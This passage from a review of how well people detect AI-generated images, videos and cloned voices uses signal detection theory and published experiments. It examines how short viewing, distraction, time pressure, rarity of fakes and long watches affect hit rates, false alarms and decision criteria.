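A phone line also obscures a clone's likeness to its target much less than it obscures the signs that the voice is synthetic. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which people took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, but were right only about 60% of the time when asked whether a voice was AI-generated. People recognise their relatives over the phone every day, so pitch, accent and rhythm evidently get through. A parent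 who answers a scam call may therefore hear a voice that sounds like their daughter's, after the line has filtered out some of the signs that it is synthetic.

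## Short viewing, distraction and urgency

People who are hurried or distracted take in less of a recording, whereas compression removes evidence from the recording itself. Someone scrolling past a clip may watch it for a second or two, and a parent on a scam call has to judge the voice while talking to the caller and deciding whether to send money.

### Looking time and sensitivity

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two answers with the diffusion decision model, which dates from the late 1970s. In the version in *Bayesian Inference for Evidence Accumulation Models with Regressors* (2023), a person starts with some initial evidence and accumulates more over time. The total drifts toward the correct answer on average, but random noise pushes it back and forth. The person answers when the total reaches one of two boundaries, which here would be "fake" and "real". Someone in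 a hurry sets the boundaries closer together, so she answers sooner, but noise more often pushes the total to the wrong boundary.

The arithmetic is simplest when the viewer doesn't choose when to stop, for example because the clip ends after two seconds. Suppose that a fake adds v units of evidence for "fake" per second on average, that a real clip subtracts v units, and that the noise has a standard deviation of s after one second. After t seconds, the averages for fake and real clips are 2vt apart. The noise has grown only to s√t, because random ups and downs partly cancel out. Dividing the distance by the noise gives the sensitivity:

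d′ = 2v√t ÷ s

Quadrupling the viewing time therefore doubles d′. A viewer with a d′ of 1.0 after four seconds would have had 0.5 after one second.

In practice, extra time helps less than this. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, tested more than 50,000 people online with 450 images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion and 149 photographs. They randomly varied how long each image stayed on screen. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the average rates using the standard formulas. Accuracy on photographs levelled off by five seconds, so the last two rows use the five-second false alarm rate.

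| Time on screen | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| 5 seconds | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.48 | 0.00 |
| 10 seconds | 0.80 | about 0.23 | 1.58 | −0.05 |
| 20 seconds | 0.82 | about 0.23 | 1.65 | −0.09 |

The formula predicts that d′ will more than double between one second and five, but it rose by only about a quarter. The formula assumes that every second brings new evidence, whereas a still picture contains a limited amount and people notice the most obvious flaws immediately. Extra time helped most with images of objects that could not work as shown, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. Accuracy on these images improved by 18% between one second and unlimited viewing, compared with 11% for images with odd anatomy or an overly glossy look. After one second, 27% of viewers recognised one of the images as AI-generated, but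 70% did after 20 seconds.

Kamali and colleagues assigned viewing times at random, so they can attribute these gains to longer viewing. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), an online quiz with 165 users, also found near-chance accuracy for fast answers and better accuracy for slow ones. However, its users set their own pace, so the slow answers may have come from more careful people.

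In the video experiment by Josephs and colleagues, the two-second limit lowered d′ only from 1.29 to 1.04. The loss was small partly because viewers in the baseline condition typically answered after 2.8 seconds, so the limit shortened the typical viewing by less than a second. The formula predicts a d′ of 1.09 for that cut, which is close to the actual result, but the match is partly luck because baseline viewers spent much longer on some clips than on others. They didn't have to watch all 12 seconds of each clip, so the experiment doesn't show how well they could have done if they had.

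### Why hurry can move the cut-off

Less evidence should lead to more misses and more false alarms. If only sensitivity had changed, the people who saw two-second clips would have had a hit rate of about 0.69 and a false alarm rate of about 0.31. Their actual rates were 0.65 and 0.28, so their criterion had also risen.

Truth bias could cause such a shift. Suppose that it makes a viewer start b units closer to "real". That head start matters more when she has little evidence to set against it:

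c = b ÷ (s√t)

Cutting viewing time to a quarter doubles the criterion, c. This could matter for someone who isn't expecting a fake, but it doesn't explain the result for two-second clips very well. The baseline viewers had a criterion of about zero, so they showed no sign of a head start that shorter viewing could magnify.

A better explanation may be that viewers can answer "fake" as soon as they spot a flaw, but can confidently answer "real" only after looking for flaws and finding none. If the clip ends before they finish looking and they have seen no flaw, "real" is the natural answer.

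Response times in the portrait study by Kim and Kim fit this explanation. People on phones were quicker to say "AI" than "real", whether they were right or wrong. Their correct answers came about half a second sooner for AI portraits than for photographs, and their wrong answers came 0.19 seconds later. Among people on computers, only the difference for correct answers was reliable. But two thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-made, and people who noticed this might have been quicker to say "AI" for that reason alone.

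Short viewing doesn't always make people more reluctant to say "fake". Kamali and colleagues' participants showed no bias towards "real" or "fake" after one second. In a different task, spotting fearful faces, the 42 participants in *Individual Differences in Detecting Rapidly Presented Fearful Faces* were slightly readier to report fear after seeing a face for 17 milliseconds (criterion −0.04) than for 200 milliseconds (0.12). Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.06 at the shorter time and 2.61 at the longer one. Short viewing reduces sensitivity much more consistently than it changes the criterion.

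### Distraction

Viewers who counted odd digits while watching made almost exactly the errors expected from a loss of sensitivity alone, and their criterion did not change significantly. Unlike the people who saw two-second clips, they could keep watching after the digits ended, which may be why they did not default to answering "real".

The experiment can't show how much of this loss came from mental effort, because the digits also drew viewers' eyes away from the face for about four seconds and the shorter test gave viewers less practice with feedback.

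Short clips and distraction did much less practical harm when the flaws were obvious. When Josephs and colleagues exaggerated the flaws, short clips and digit counting each cut viewers' d′ by about a fifth, from 3.75 to just under 3.1. The proportional drop was about the same for ordinary fakes, but viewers shown the exaggerated flaws still caught at least 93% of the fakes because even their reduced sensitivity was high.

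#### The voice-clone experiment

In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Marcel Gohsen and colleagues found no clear harm from distraction. They cloned the voices of four British and American newsreaders, using at least an hour of speech for each. The clones read the same words as the real recordings, so listeners couldn't use the wording to tell them apart, and the researchers edited out audible glitches. Thirty people aged 20 to 36 first heard about 15 seconds of each real voice. They then judged two sets of 24 clips, each 11 to 15 seconds long, played through laptop speakers.

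During one set, participants only listened. During the other, they also did a simple memory task, a version of the 1-back task. A new digit appeared on a screen every 0.8 seconds, and they had to press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Half of the participants started with the set that included the memory task.

Accuracy was 68% without the memory task and 66% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.6). Across both sets, participants caught 63% of the clones and wrongly flagged 30% of the real recordings, which gives a d′ of about 0.86 and a c of 0.10. With the memory task, results varied more between participants on clones (the standard deviation rose from 17 to 24 percentage points) and less on real recordings (it fell from 19 to 14 points).

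In a second experiment, the same people judged eight clips that accompanied news footage in which the speaker never appeared. Nothing in the footage indicated whether the voice was real, yet accuracy rose to 75%. Participants caught 71% of the clones and wrongly flagged 22% of the real voices, for a d′ of about 1.33. Accuracy was significantly higher than with listening alone (p = 0.03) and with the memory task (p = 0.005).

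Gohsen and colleagues suggest that the footage may have helped through the accessory stimulus effect, in which an irrelevant sight or sound speeds up people's reactions to something else. Practice is a simpler explanation, because the footage always came last, after 48 other clips. Accuracy had already risen from 65% in the first set to 68% in the second, whichever task came first. That rise was not statistically significant, but another of the same size would account for about half of the later improvement. The clips with footage also used different recordings from the earlier ones, and each person judged only eight of them. Playing the same clips with and without footage, in random order, would show whether the footage itself helped.

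#### Why the two experiments differ

The results on distraction conflict less than they seem to. In the video experiment, counting digits lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. The voice experiment had only 30 people, so its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about four, including a loss as large as the one in the video experiment.

The memory task was also easy. Only 11 of the 30 participants found judging voices easier without it, while 13 noticed no difference and six found judging easier with it. Counting odd digits, by contrast, requires keeping a running total, and those digits came almost twice as fast.

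The medium may also matter. Digits on a video draw viewers' eyes away from the face, but listeners can read digits on a screen and still hear the voice. The voice experiment therefore provides little evidence about phone calls in which the listener has to follow an argument and reply, because following the argument and judging the voice both depend on the same speech.

An experiment with ordinary phishing emails also found no harm from a second task. In *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* (Nasser, Morrison and colleagues, 2020), 50 students judged emails on one screen while routing trains on another. Detection did not get worse as the number of railway lines rose from two to four, and may have improved slightly (p = 0.06). The hardest stage always came last, so practice may have hidden some harm. The students also set their own pace on the emails, so they could make up for looking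 away at the trains by spending longer on an email.

*SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, describes an experiment by Vishwanath and colleagues in which participants who had a lot of email were more likely to respond to phishing. The volume may have left them less time for each message, whereas Nasser's students could take as long as they liked.

*Human Cognitive Processing Strategies in the Detection of AI-Generated Synthetic Media*, a human-factors study of text, images and video, found that people took longer over text and images than over video and gave more extreme judgments. It concluded that text and images require more mental effort, while movement helps people notice problems intuitively.

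The study inferred effort from response times and did not give anyone an extra task, so it doesn't show how distraction affects detection. Response times are also hard to interpret. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will* (2023) explains that, in the diffusion model, they depend on how quickly a person gathers evidence, how much evidence she needs before deciding, and how long other steps take, such as pressing a button. Text may take longer because people have to read it. A quick answer to a video may mean that the evidence was clear or that the viewer decided on very little evidence.

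### Time limits and stress

Some of the best evidence on time pressure comes from ordinary phishing and scam messages, not AI fakes. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 university students and staff to judge 18 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones. Some had five minutes for the task, about eight seconds per email. The others worked at their own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of email apart, was 1.00 with the limit and 1.19 without it, a modest loss given that the limit cut the time by at least half.

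Jones and colleagues included genuine emails because an earlier experiment by Yan and Gozu had used only phishing emails. Its participants caught more phishing when they read carefully than when they answered at first glance, but greater suspicion alone could have produced the same result.

Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, found a larger effect among 170 people in China who judged 16 scenarios, half of them scams. Participants' d′ was 1.70 with a time limit and 2.49 without one. These figures appear to be sums of the separate d′ values for two kinds of scam, so the averages, about 0.85 and 1.25, would be fairer to compare with other studies.

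The limit was fairly generous, at least as long as the other group had taken on average, such as 40 seconds for a scenario that had taken 36. But the instructions warned participants that missing answers could affect their payment, and participants reported feeling more pressure. Feeling rushed may therefore have caused some of the harm, although the experiment did not separate its effect from that of having less time.

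Time pressure reduced sensitivity for scams that threatened a loss, such as a false accusation of money laundering, but made no significant difference for scams that promised a gain. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people quickly notice when an offer is too good to be true, which is a strong clue, but need longer to check a threat. In the accumulation model, evidence builds up faster for the implausible offer. The explanation is reasonable, but each person saw only four scams of each kind, so a few unusual scenarios could have produced the difference.

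Both studies compared the groups only on sensitivity, so they do not show whether hurried people also became more or less willing to call a message fraudulent.

There is less evidence on acute stress. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a 2020 review of attacks that work by manipulating people, concluded that researchers had not yet examined the direct effects of acute stress on such attacks. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) measured physiological stress and found no significant correlation with how often people fell for phishing. That result is weak evidence about someone who has just heard that her child is in hospital, because differences in stress between study participants are not the same as sudden fear.

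The same study linked shorter reading times to falling for some phishing emails. Among people who clicked the link in a fake Google Docs invitation, those who fell for it had read the email for three seconds, compared with seven for those who did not. For another email with a convincing web address, the times were six and 16 seconds. There was no significant difference for an email that was easy to recognise as phishing. Participants chose how long to read, so haste may have caused the mistakes, or people who already trusted the email may have seen no reason to keep reading.

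### Urgent demands and the advice to slow down

In 2019, fraudsters used a cloned voice to impersonate the chief executive of a German company and persuaded the head of its British subsidiary to transfer $243,000, according to *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026). Callers in such frauds often demand immediate payment. We can't tell from one case how much urgency contributes, because a convincing voice and a senior job title might have been enough without it.

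The usual theory is that urgent wording captures attention, so people overlook the sender, the spelling and other signs of fraud. *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, a review of research on online fraud, describes evidence for this but also cites work in which the need for a quick decision did not change how people processed phishing emails. A message that sounds urgent may have less effect than a real time limit because the reader can ignore the deadline, which is harder to do when a caller stays on the line.

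Advice to slow down often goes beyond the evidence for it. The World Economic Forum's *To avoid online scams we need to slow down new research says* (2023) describes a study in which people who did better on reasoning puzzles were also better at telling fake websites from real ones. This is a correlation, and the study did not test whether slowing down helps. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Designing safeguards against deepfake deception in the digital age* similarly proposes adding friction to give people time to think about possible deepfakes, but it does not measure whether this helps.

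Kamali and colleagues' experiment, which randomised viewing times, supports the advice to look longer at images, but the benefit is limited. Increasing the viewing time from one second to 20 raised the share of AI images that people detected by 10 percentage points, yet they still missed 18%. In Arisoy and colleagues' experiment, people watched face-swapped celebrity videos for as long as they liked and still accepted 27% of them as authentic.

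The advice is weaker for cloned voices. Gohsen and colleagues cite an experiment by Mai and colleagues in which neither replaying the clips nor spending longer on the task significantly affected detection. If a listener can barely hear any difference between a clone and a real voice, listening longer gives her little extra evidence. A pause during a suspicious call is more useful if she uses it to hang up and call the person back on a known number.

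## Why rare fakes are missed

People miss a larger share of targets, in this case fakes, when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of all items that are targets. Rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they say "fake", whereas hurry and distraction mainly make them worse at telling fakes from real items. Half of the items in a typical experiment are fake, but a bank clerk who checks identity videos may see hundreds of genuine customers for every impostor.

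### Searching for rare objects

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005 with simulated airport baggage screening. People looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects in a greyscale picture (described in Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017). They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and up to 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

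Older experiments had already found that people miss rare signals during long watches, but those signals appeared briefly, so anyone who looked away could miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening tasks, the picture stays until the person moves on. People who miss a rare tool have therefore chosen to stop looking.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes two decisions that could cause these misses: when to give up and answer "absent" (the quitting threshold), and how much evidence to require before accepting an object as a target (the criterion). If nearly every picture contains no target, a quick "absent" is nearly always right, so people stop sooner and demand more evidence. Someone checking a video also has to decide how long to look for flaws and how odd a jawline must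 look before calling the video fake.

According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who keep answering "absent" may also start to give that response too quickly out of habit. They catch some of these errors if they get a chance to correct their last answer.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players scanned luggage for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had little practice with the rarest items, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap. A moderator who sees face swaps every day could have the same difficulty with a new kind of fake, even if fakes are common in her queue.

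#### Radiologists

Experts also miss rare targets at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Because the additions were gradual, the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one sitting of about three hours.

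The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later test. They also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% versus 27%), although that difference was not statistically significant. Most of the missed cancers were visible. In the later test, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

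The criterion, calculated with the standard formulas, was −0.28 in the test and 0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists needed more evidence of cancer when it was rare. Sensitivity was also lower in the clinic (1.37, compared with 1.79 in the test), but with only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, this difference could easily be due to chance. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not change the AUC.

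The clinic and the test differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient's health is at stake. That seems right, but interruptions and a heavy workload in the clinic could have caused some of the misses.

### Rare deepfakes

The low-prevalence effect also occurs with deepfakes. When Josephs and colleagues cut the share of fakes from 50% to 20%, viewers' hit rate fell from 73.3% to 54.8%, a bigger drop than heavy compression, short clips or distraction caused. Viewers became less willing to call a clip fake, as the criterion rose from about zero to 0.48 and the false alarm rate fell to 16%. They could still tell fakes from real clips about as well as before, since the small fall in sensitivity was not statistically significant.

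Boredom is another possible explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions of who would miss a target.

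If that is right, many misses are lapses of attention, and asking people to be more suspicious would not prevent them. But Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much but not all of the effect, partly because the statistical models they compared often fitted about equally well. The group with rare targets also reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a target, but not clearly more on displays without one. People could not know in advance which displays would contain a target, so their reports may partly reflect how the search had just gone.

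Lapses in attention don't fit the deepfake results very well. If viewers had ignored a quarter of the clips and let them pass, hits would have dropped to about the observed level, but false alarms would have dropped only to 21%. A higher cut-off with no loss of sensitivity would have lowered them to 14%, closer to the actual 16%. But the viewers judged only 100 clips each, and lapses may matter more in longer sessions.

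When fakes were rare, majority verdicts were correct for 82% of clips, only two points below the baseline. That small drop may be misleading, because if one in five clips in the low-prevalence test was fake, a panel that called every clip real would have scored 80%. Pooling opinions cancels out individual mistakes but can't correct a shared reluctance to call clips fake.

### The best cut-off

It can be sensible to hesitate to call something fake when fakes are rare. Signal detection theory gives the cut-off that minimises the total harm from errors, assuming correct answers do no harm.

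Suppose that a clip makes a certain impression on the viewer, and that p is the share of clips that are fake. The expected cost of letting the clip pass is the probability that it is fake times the cost of a miss. The expected cost of flagging it is the probability that it is real times the cost of a false alarm. She should say "fake" when flagging has the lower expected cost. By Bayes' rule, this happens when the impression is more than β times as likely to come from a fake as from a real clip, where

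β = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

To turn β into a criterion, measure impressions from the midpoint between the two bell curves, so that the curve for fakes is centred at d′/2 and the curve for real clips at −d′/2. If the curves are equally wide, an impression at x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a fake. Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

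c = ln β ÷ d′

The table applies the formula to the baseline sensitivity measured by Josephs and colleagues, a d′ of 1.29.

| Share of items that are fake | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 0 | 74% | 26% | 74% |
| 20% | equal | 1.07 | 33% | 4% | 66% |
| 1% | equal | 3.56 | 0.2% | 0.001% | 58% |
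| 1% | 10 times | 1.78 | 13% | 0.8% | 14% |
| 1% | 99 times | 0 | 74% | 26% | 3% |

When one item in a hundred is fake and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag almost nothing and miss 99.8% of the fakes. That policy makes no sense for fraud or cancer screening, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the extra harm exactly offsets the rarity of fakes, and the best criterion returns to zero. A higher criterion is therefore a mistake only if it is higher than the relative harms justify.

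Josephs and colleagues' viewers used a criterion of 0.48, less than halfway to the 1.07 that would have been best if misses and false alarms were equally bad. They were right about 78% of the time, while the best criterion would have given about 83% and calling everything real would have given 80%. They behaved as if a miss were a little over twice as bad as a false alarm, although they may just have adjusted too little. By the same calculation, the radiologists in the clinic behaved as if a missed cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. They may still have been too reluctant to report cancer, because a missed cancer could easily be worse than that.

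Rarity matters less when fakes are obvious, because the best criterion is ln β divided by d′, and high sensitivity (d′) keeps it close to zero. When Josephs and colleagues exaggerated the fakes' flaws, viewers caught 95% of them whether fakes made up half of the clips or a fifth. An easy task may also explain why rare targets did not produce more misses in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even among novices. The researchers suggest that their task was fairly easy.

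### The cost of false suspicion

When fakes are rare and reviewers keep a neutral cut-off, most of the items they flag will be real. If the baseline viewers, with a hit rate of 0.733 and a false alarm rate of 0.281, checked 10,000 items of which 100 were fake, they would catch about 73 fakes but also flag about 2,782 real items. Only about 2.6% of their flags would be correct.

A viewer with ordinary sensitivity can't fix this by moving her cut-off. With a sensitivity (d′) of 1.29, she would need a cut-off of about 3.3 for half of her flags to be correct, and she would then catch only four of every thousand fakes. To catch 73% of the fakes with half of her flags correct, she would need a d′ of about 3.1, well above people's averages on ordinary deepfakes.

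The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If a bank calls the customer back on a known number, the customer loses only a few minutes, so flagging many genuine customers may be acceptable. If a platform deletes a genuine video or a newspaper discards a witness's recording, the harm is much greater. A quick second check reduces the harm from a false alarm and, by the formula, lowers the best criterion.

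False suspicion can also do harm when nobody formally flags a recording. Müller and Choong warn that recordings lose their value as evidence in journalism and in court if listeners routinely doubt them, even when nobody has made a fake. If 1% of voices were synthetic and listeners had the same hit and false alarm rates as in Müller and Choong's listening game, about 2% of the voices they called fake would be fake.

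A general warning that fakes are present can lead people to blame the wrong item, because it doesn't tell them which one is fake. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports an experiment with videos of the actor Tom Cruise. People who watched a deepfake in a natural setting were no more likely than others to notice anything unusual. Another group was told that at least one of five videos was a deepfake and asked to pick out any fakes. Only one video was fake, but 78.4% of the group failed to select that video alone. Among those who chose just one video, 60.7% chose a genuine one. The other 39.3% were right, about twice the rate expected from guessing, so people did see some difference between the deepfake and the genuine videos.

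### Feedback, rewards and bursts of frequent targets

Feedback alone doesn't remove viewers' bias against answering "fake" when fakes are rare. Viewers in a study by Josephs and colleagues developed this bias despite getting feedback after every answer. The feedback may even have encouraged it by showing them how rare fakes were.

Without feedback, people might become more willing to call a clip fake as fakes become rarer. In experiments, people judged whether single dots on a scale from blue to purple were blue. As blue dots became rarer, those who received feedback became more reluctant to say "blue", while those who received none became more willing to say it, as if their idea of blue had expanded. People scrolling through a feed rarely learn whether a clip was fake, so they may not become as reluctant to call clips fake as the viewers in the deepfake experiment did. Josephs and colleagues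 did not test rare fakes without feedback.

Rewards can help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. Josephs and colleagues cite an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which financial incentives did not improve deepfake detection. According to the formula, a reward should lower the criterion only if it makes a miss worse for the reviewer relative to a false alarm, so paying equally for every correct answer gives a reviewer no reason to flag more.

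Many other remedies have failed to remove the effect in experiments. Becker and colleagues review several, including making people wait before answering, showing each display in two halves, and using an eye tracker to show people which areas they had not yet looked at. Results conflict on whether having two people search helps.

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misses, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones. The bursts also increased false alarms, and a lower criterion for reporting a target would produce both effects.

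Airport screeners responded similarly. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later study by Wolfe's team in which screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. Screeners detected a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when weapons were rare again.

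Becker and colleagues repeated the burst experiment with letters. Students searched for a T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Halfway through, some students saw 50 extra displays, half of them containing a T, and received feedback on these. Others saw 50 extra displays that all contained a T, scattered among the ordinary ones. Both groups found more of the rare targets on the ordinary displays without raising significantly more false alarms.

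Becker and colleagues infer that sensitivity improved, but false alarms were so rare that a change in criterion would have been hard to see. In a follow-up with scattered targets, hits rose from 68% to 76%. A lower criterion could produce that rise while raising a false alarm rate of 1% to only about 1.8%.

The eye movements in the follow-up are better evidence that more than the criterion changed. People inspected about 17 of the 24 letters before correctly answering "absent", with or without the extra targets, so they were not searching more thoroughly. But with the extra targets, they were less likely to miss a target by never looking at it. The extra targets seem to have drawn their eyes to letters of the right shape.

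This benefit was narrow. In an experiment with two possible targets, T and O, people who saw only one in the extra displays got no better at finding the other. Showing a reviewer a burst of face swaps may therefore do little to help them notice a cloned voice or the output of a new video generator.

One experiment suggests that people can practice intensively on fakes without becoming much more suspicious. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), analysts trained on 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while their criterion fell by a statistically insignificant 0.12. Even if that drop is real, it is about a quarter of the shift that rare fakes caused in the deepfake experiment. Such training can help analysts tell real images from AI-generated ones, but it probably wouldn't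 cancel the reluctance to call something fake that develops when fakes are rare.

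## What long watches do to detection

In laboratory tasks, people who watch for rare signals usually catch fewer of them as the watch goes on, even when the signals don't become rarer. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Almost all the evidence comes from tasks with dials, lights, radar screens and medical scans, so any conclusion about AI fakes is an inference from other tasks.

Time-on-task fatigue is the loss of performance that builds up while a person keeps doing one task. Sleepiness is the pressure to fall asleep, which depends on the time of day and how long the person has been awake. A moderator who slept well may still do worse after 40 minutes of clips, and a break or a different task may be enough to restore her performance. If she has been up all night, she needs sleep. The two problems can compound each other. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025),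 a history of the research, lists sleep loss among the things that make performance decline faster during a task.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they had been watching their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his main experiment in 1948. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the task. A pointer moved around a blank dial one step per second and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of movements.

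Detection dropped after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of a two-hour watch. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports an initial drop of about 10%, followed by a slower decline. People who rested for half an hour after the first 30 minutes recovered completely. Others did not rest but received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Telling people to be especially alert while an imaginary aircraft crossed a danger zone had no effect.

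Later experiments found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies of simple visual signals and concluded that the loss was small for stationary signals, such as a change in brightness, and larger for moving ones, which he put down to tired eyes. He also complained that most researchers had not properly measured how well people detected signals before the watch began, which makes it hard to say how much their detection declined.

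Some long watches produce little or no decline in detection. The National Academies chapter describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored six to 36 sources for several hours and did about as well at the end as at the start. They missed many signals throughout, so a stable detection rate can still be low.

### The dispute over what declines

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether long watches lower sensitivity or raise the criterion. That year, two teams applied signal detection theory to the question. Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion rose while sensitivity held steady. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, whose participants looked for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that sensitivity fell.

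By the late 1970s, the evidence favoured a change in criterion over a loss of sensitivity as the explanation for declining detection. Klein and Feltmate describe a review by Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, which found that people consistently became stricter about what they reported as a watch went on. Sensitivity usually stayed the same, and when it fell, the drop was about 20%. Parasuraman then argued that sensitivity fell only when items arrived quickly, at least one every 2.5 seconds, and people had to compare each item with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. He found no such loss when each item contained everything needed for the comparison, such as a pair of lights in which one might be dimmer.

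A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks. It covered 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions, and the average effect size was 0.71. This is the fall in sensitivity divided by a measure of random variation within the experiment, not the fall in d′ itself. Because that measure leaves out stable differences between people, the effects look larger than they would on a more familiar scale.

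The loss depended on how pace, memory demands and the type of material combined. When people compared sights or sounds with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest pace to 1.0 at the fastest. For letters or numbers that they could compare directly, it rose from almost nothing to 0.5. Pace mattered much less in the other two combinations of memory demands and material. Only four of the 138 conditions used letters or numbers at a slow pace, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about unhurried reading.

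#### False alarms too rare to measure

In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many of these losses of sensitivity were artefacts. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but people in vigilance experiments often make almost no false alarms to begin with. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that only hits then have room to fall, which looks just like a loss of sensitivity.

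Suppose a reviewer has a true d′ of 4 and checks 100 real items at the start of her shift and another 100 at the end. Her cut-off rises during the shift, so her hit rate drops from 84% to 50%. She will probably make no false alarms in either set. The log-linear correction turns zero out of 100 into 0.5 out of 101 both times, so her measured d′ falls from about 3.6 to 2.6, although only her cut-off has moved.

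Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. The other group also saw the names of animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets and appeared as often as the targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers counted every word. When they compared the targets only with these other animals, sensitivity held steady and the criterion still rose.

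Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* that Thomson's team had misread earlier research and relied on an unusual task. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but reject the conclusion that sensitivity never falls. They have a good case, because Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity in conditions that mostly produced plenty of false alarms. Something other than a shortage of false alarms must explain that loss, possibly lapses of attention.

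### How lapses pass for a loss of sensitivity

If a viewer answers "real" whenever her attention lapses, and λ is the share of trials with a lapse, her hit rate and false alarm rate are:

H = (1 − λ) × Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = (1 − λ) × Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ reverses the z function, turning a z-score back into a proportion. The Φ terms are the hit and false alarm rates for someone who is paying attention, and lapses reduce both by the same factor.

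The table shows what a researcher would calculate from the standard formulas if she ignored lapses. The viewer's true sensitivity and criterion are the same in every row.

| Trials with a lapse | Subtle fakes: H and F | Measured d′ | Measured c | Obvious fakes: H and F | Measured d′ | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73, 0.27 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.93, 0.07 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.65, 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.15 | 0.84, 0.06 | 2.55 | 0.28 |
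| 20% | 0.58, 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.75, 0.05 | 2.28 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.51, 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.65, 0.05 | 2.07 | 0.64 |

Lapses on a fifth of trials cut measured d′ by 19% for subtle fakes and 24% for obvious ones. The losses in Swets's review are about the same size, so lapses could have produced them without any change in what people could see.

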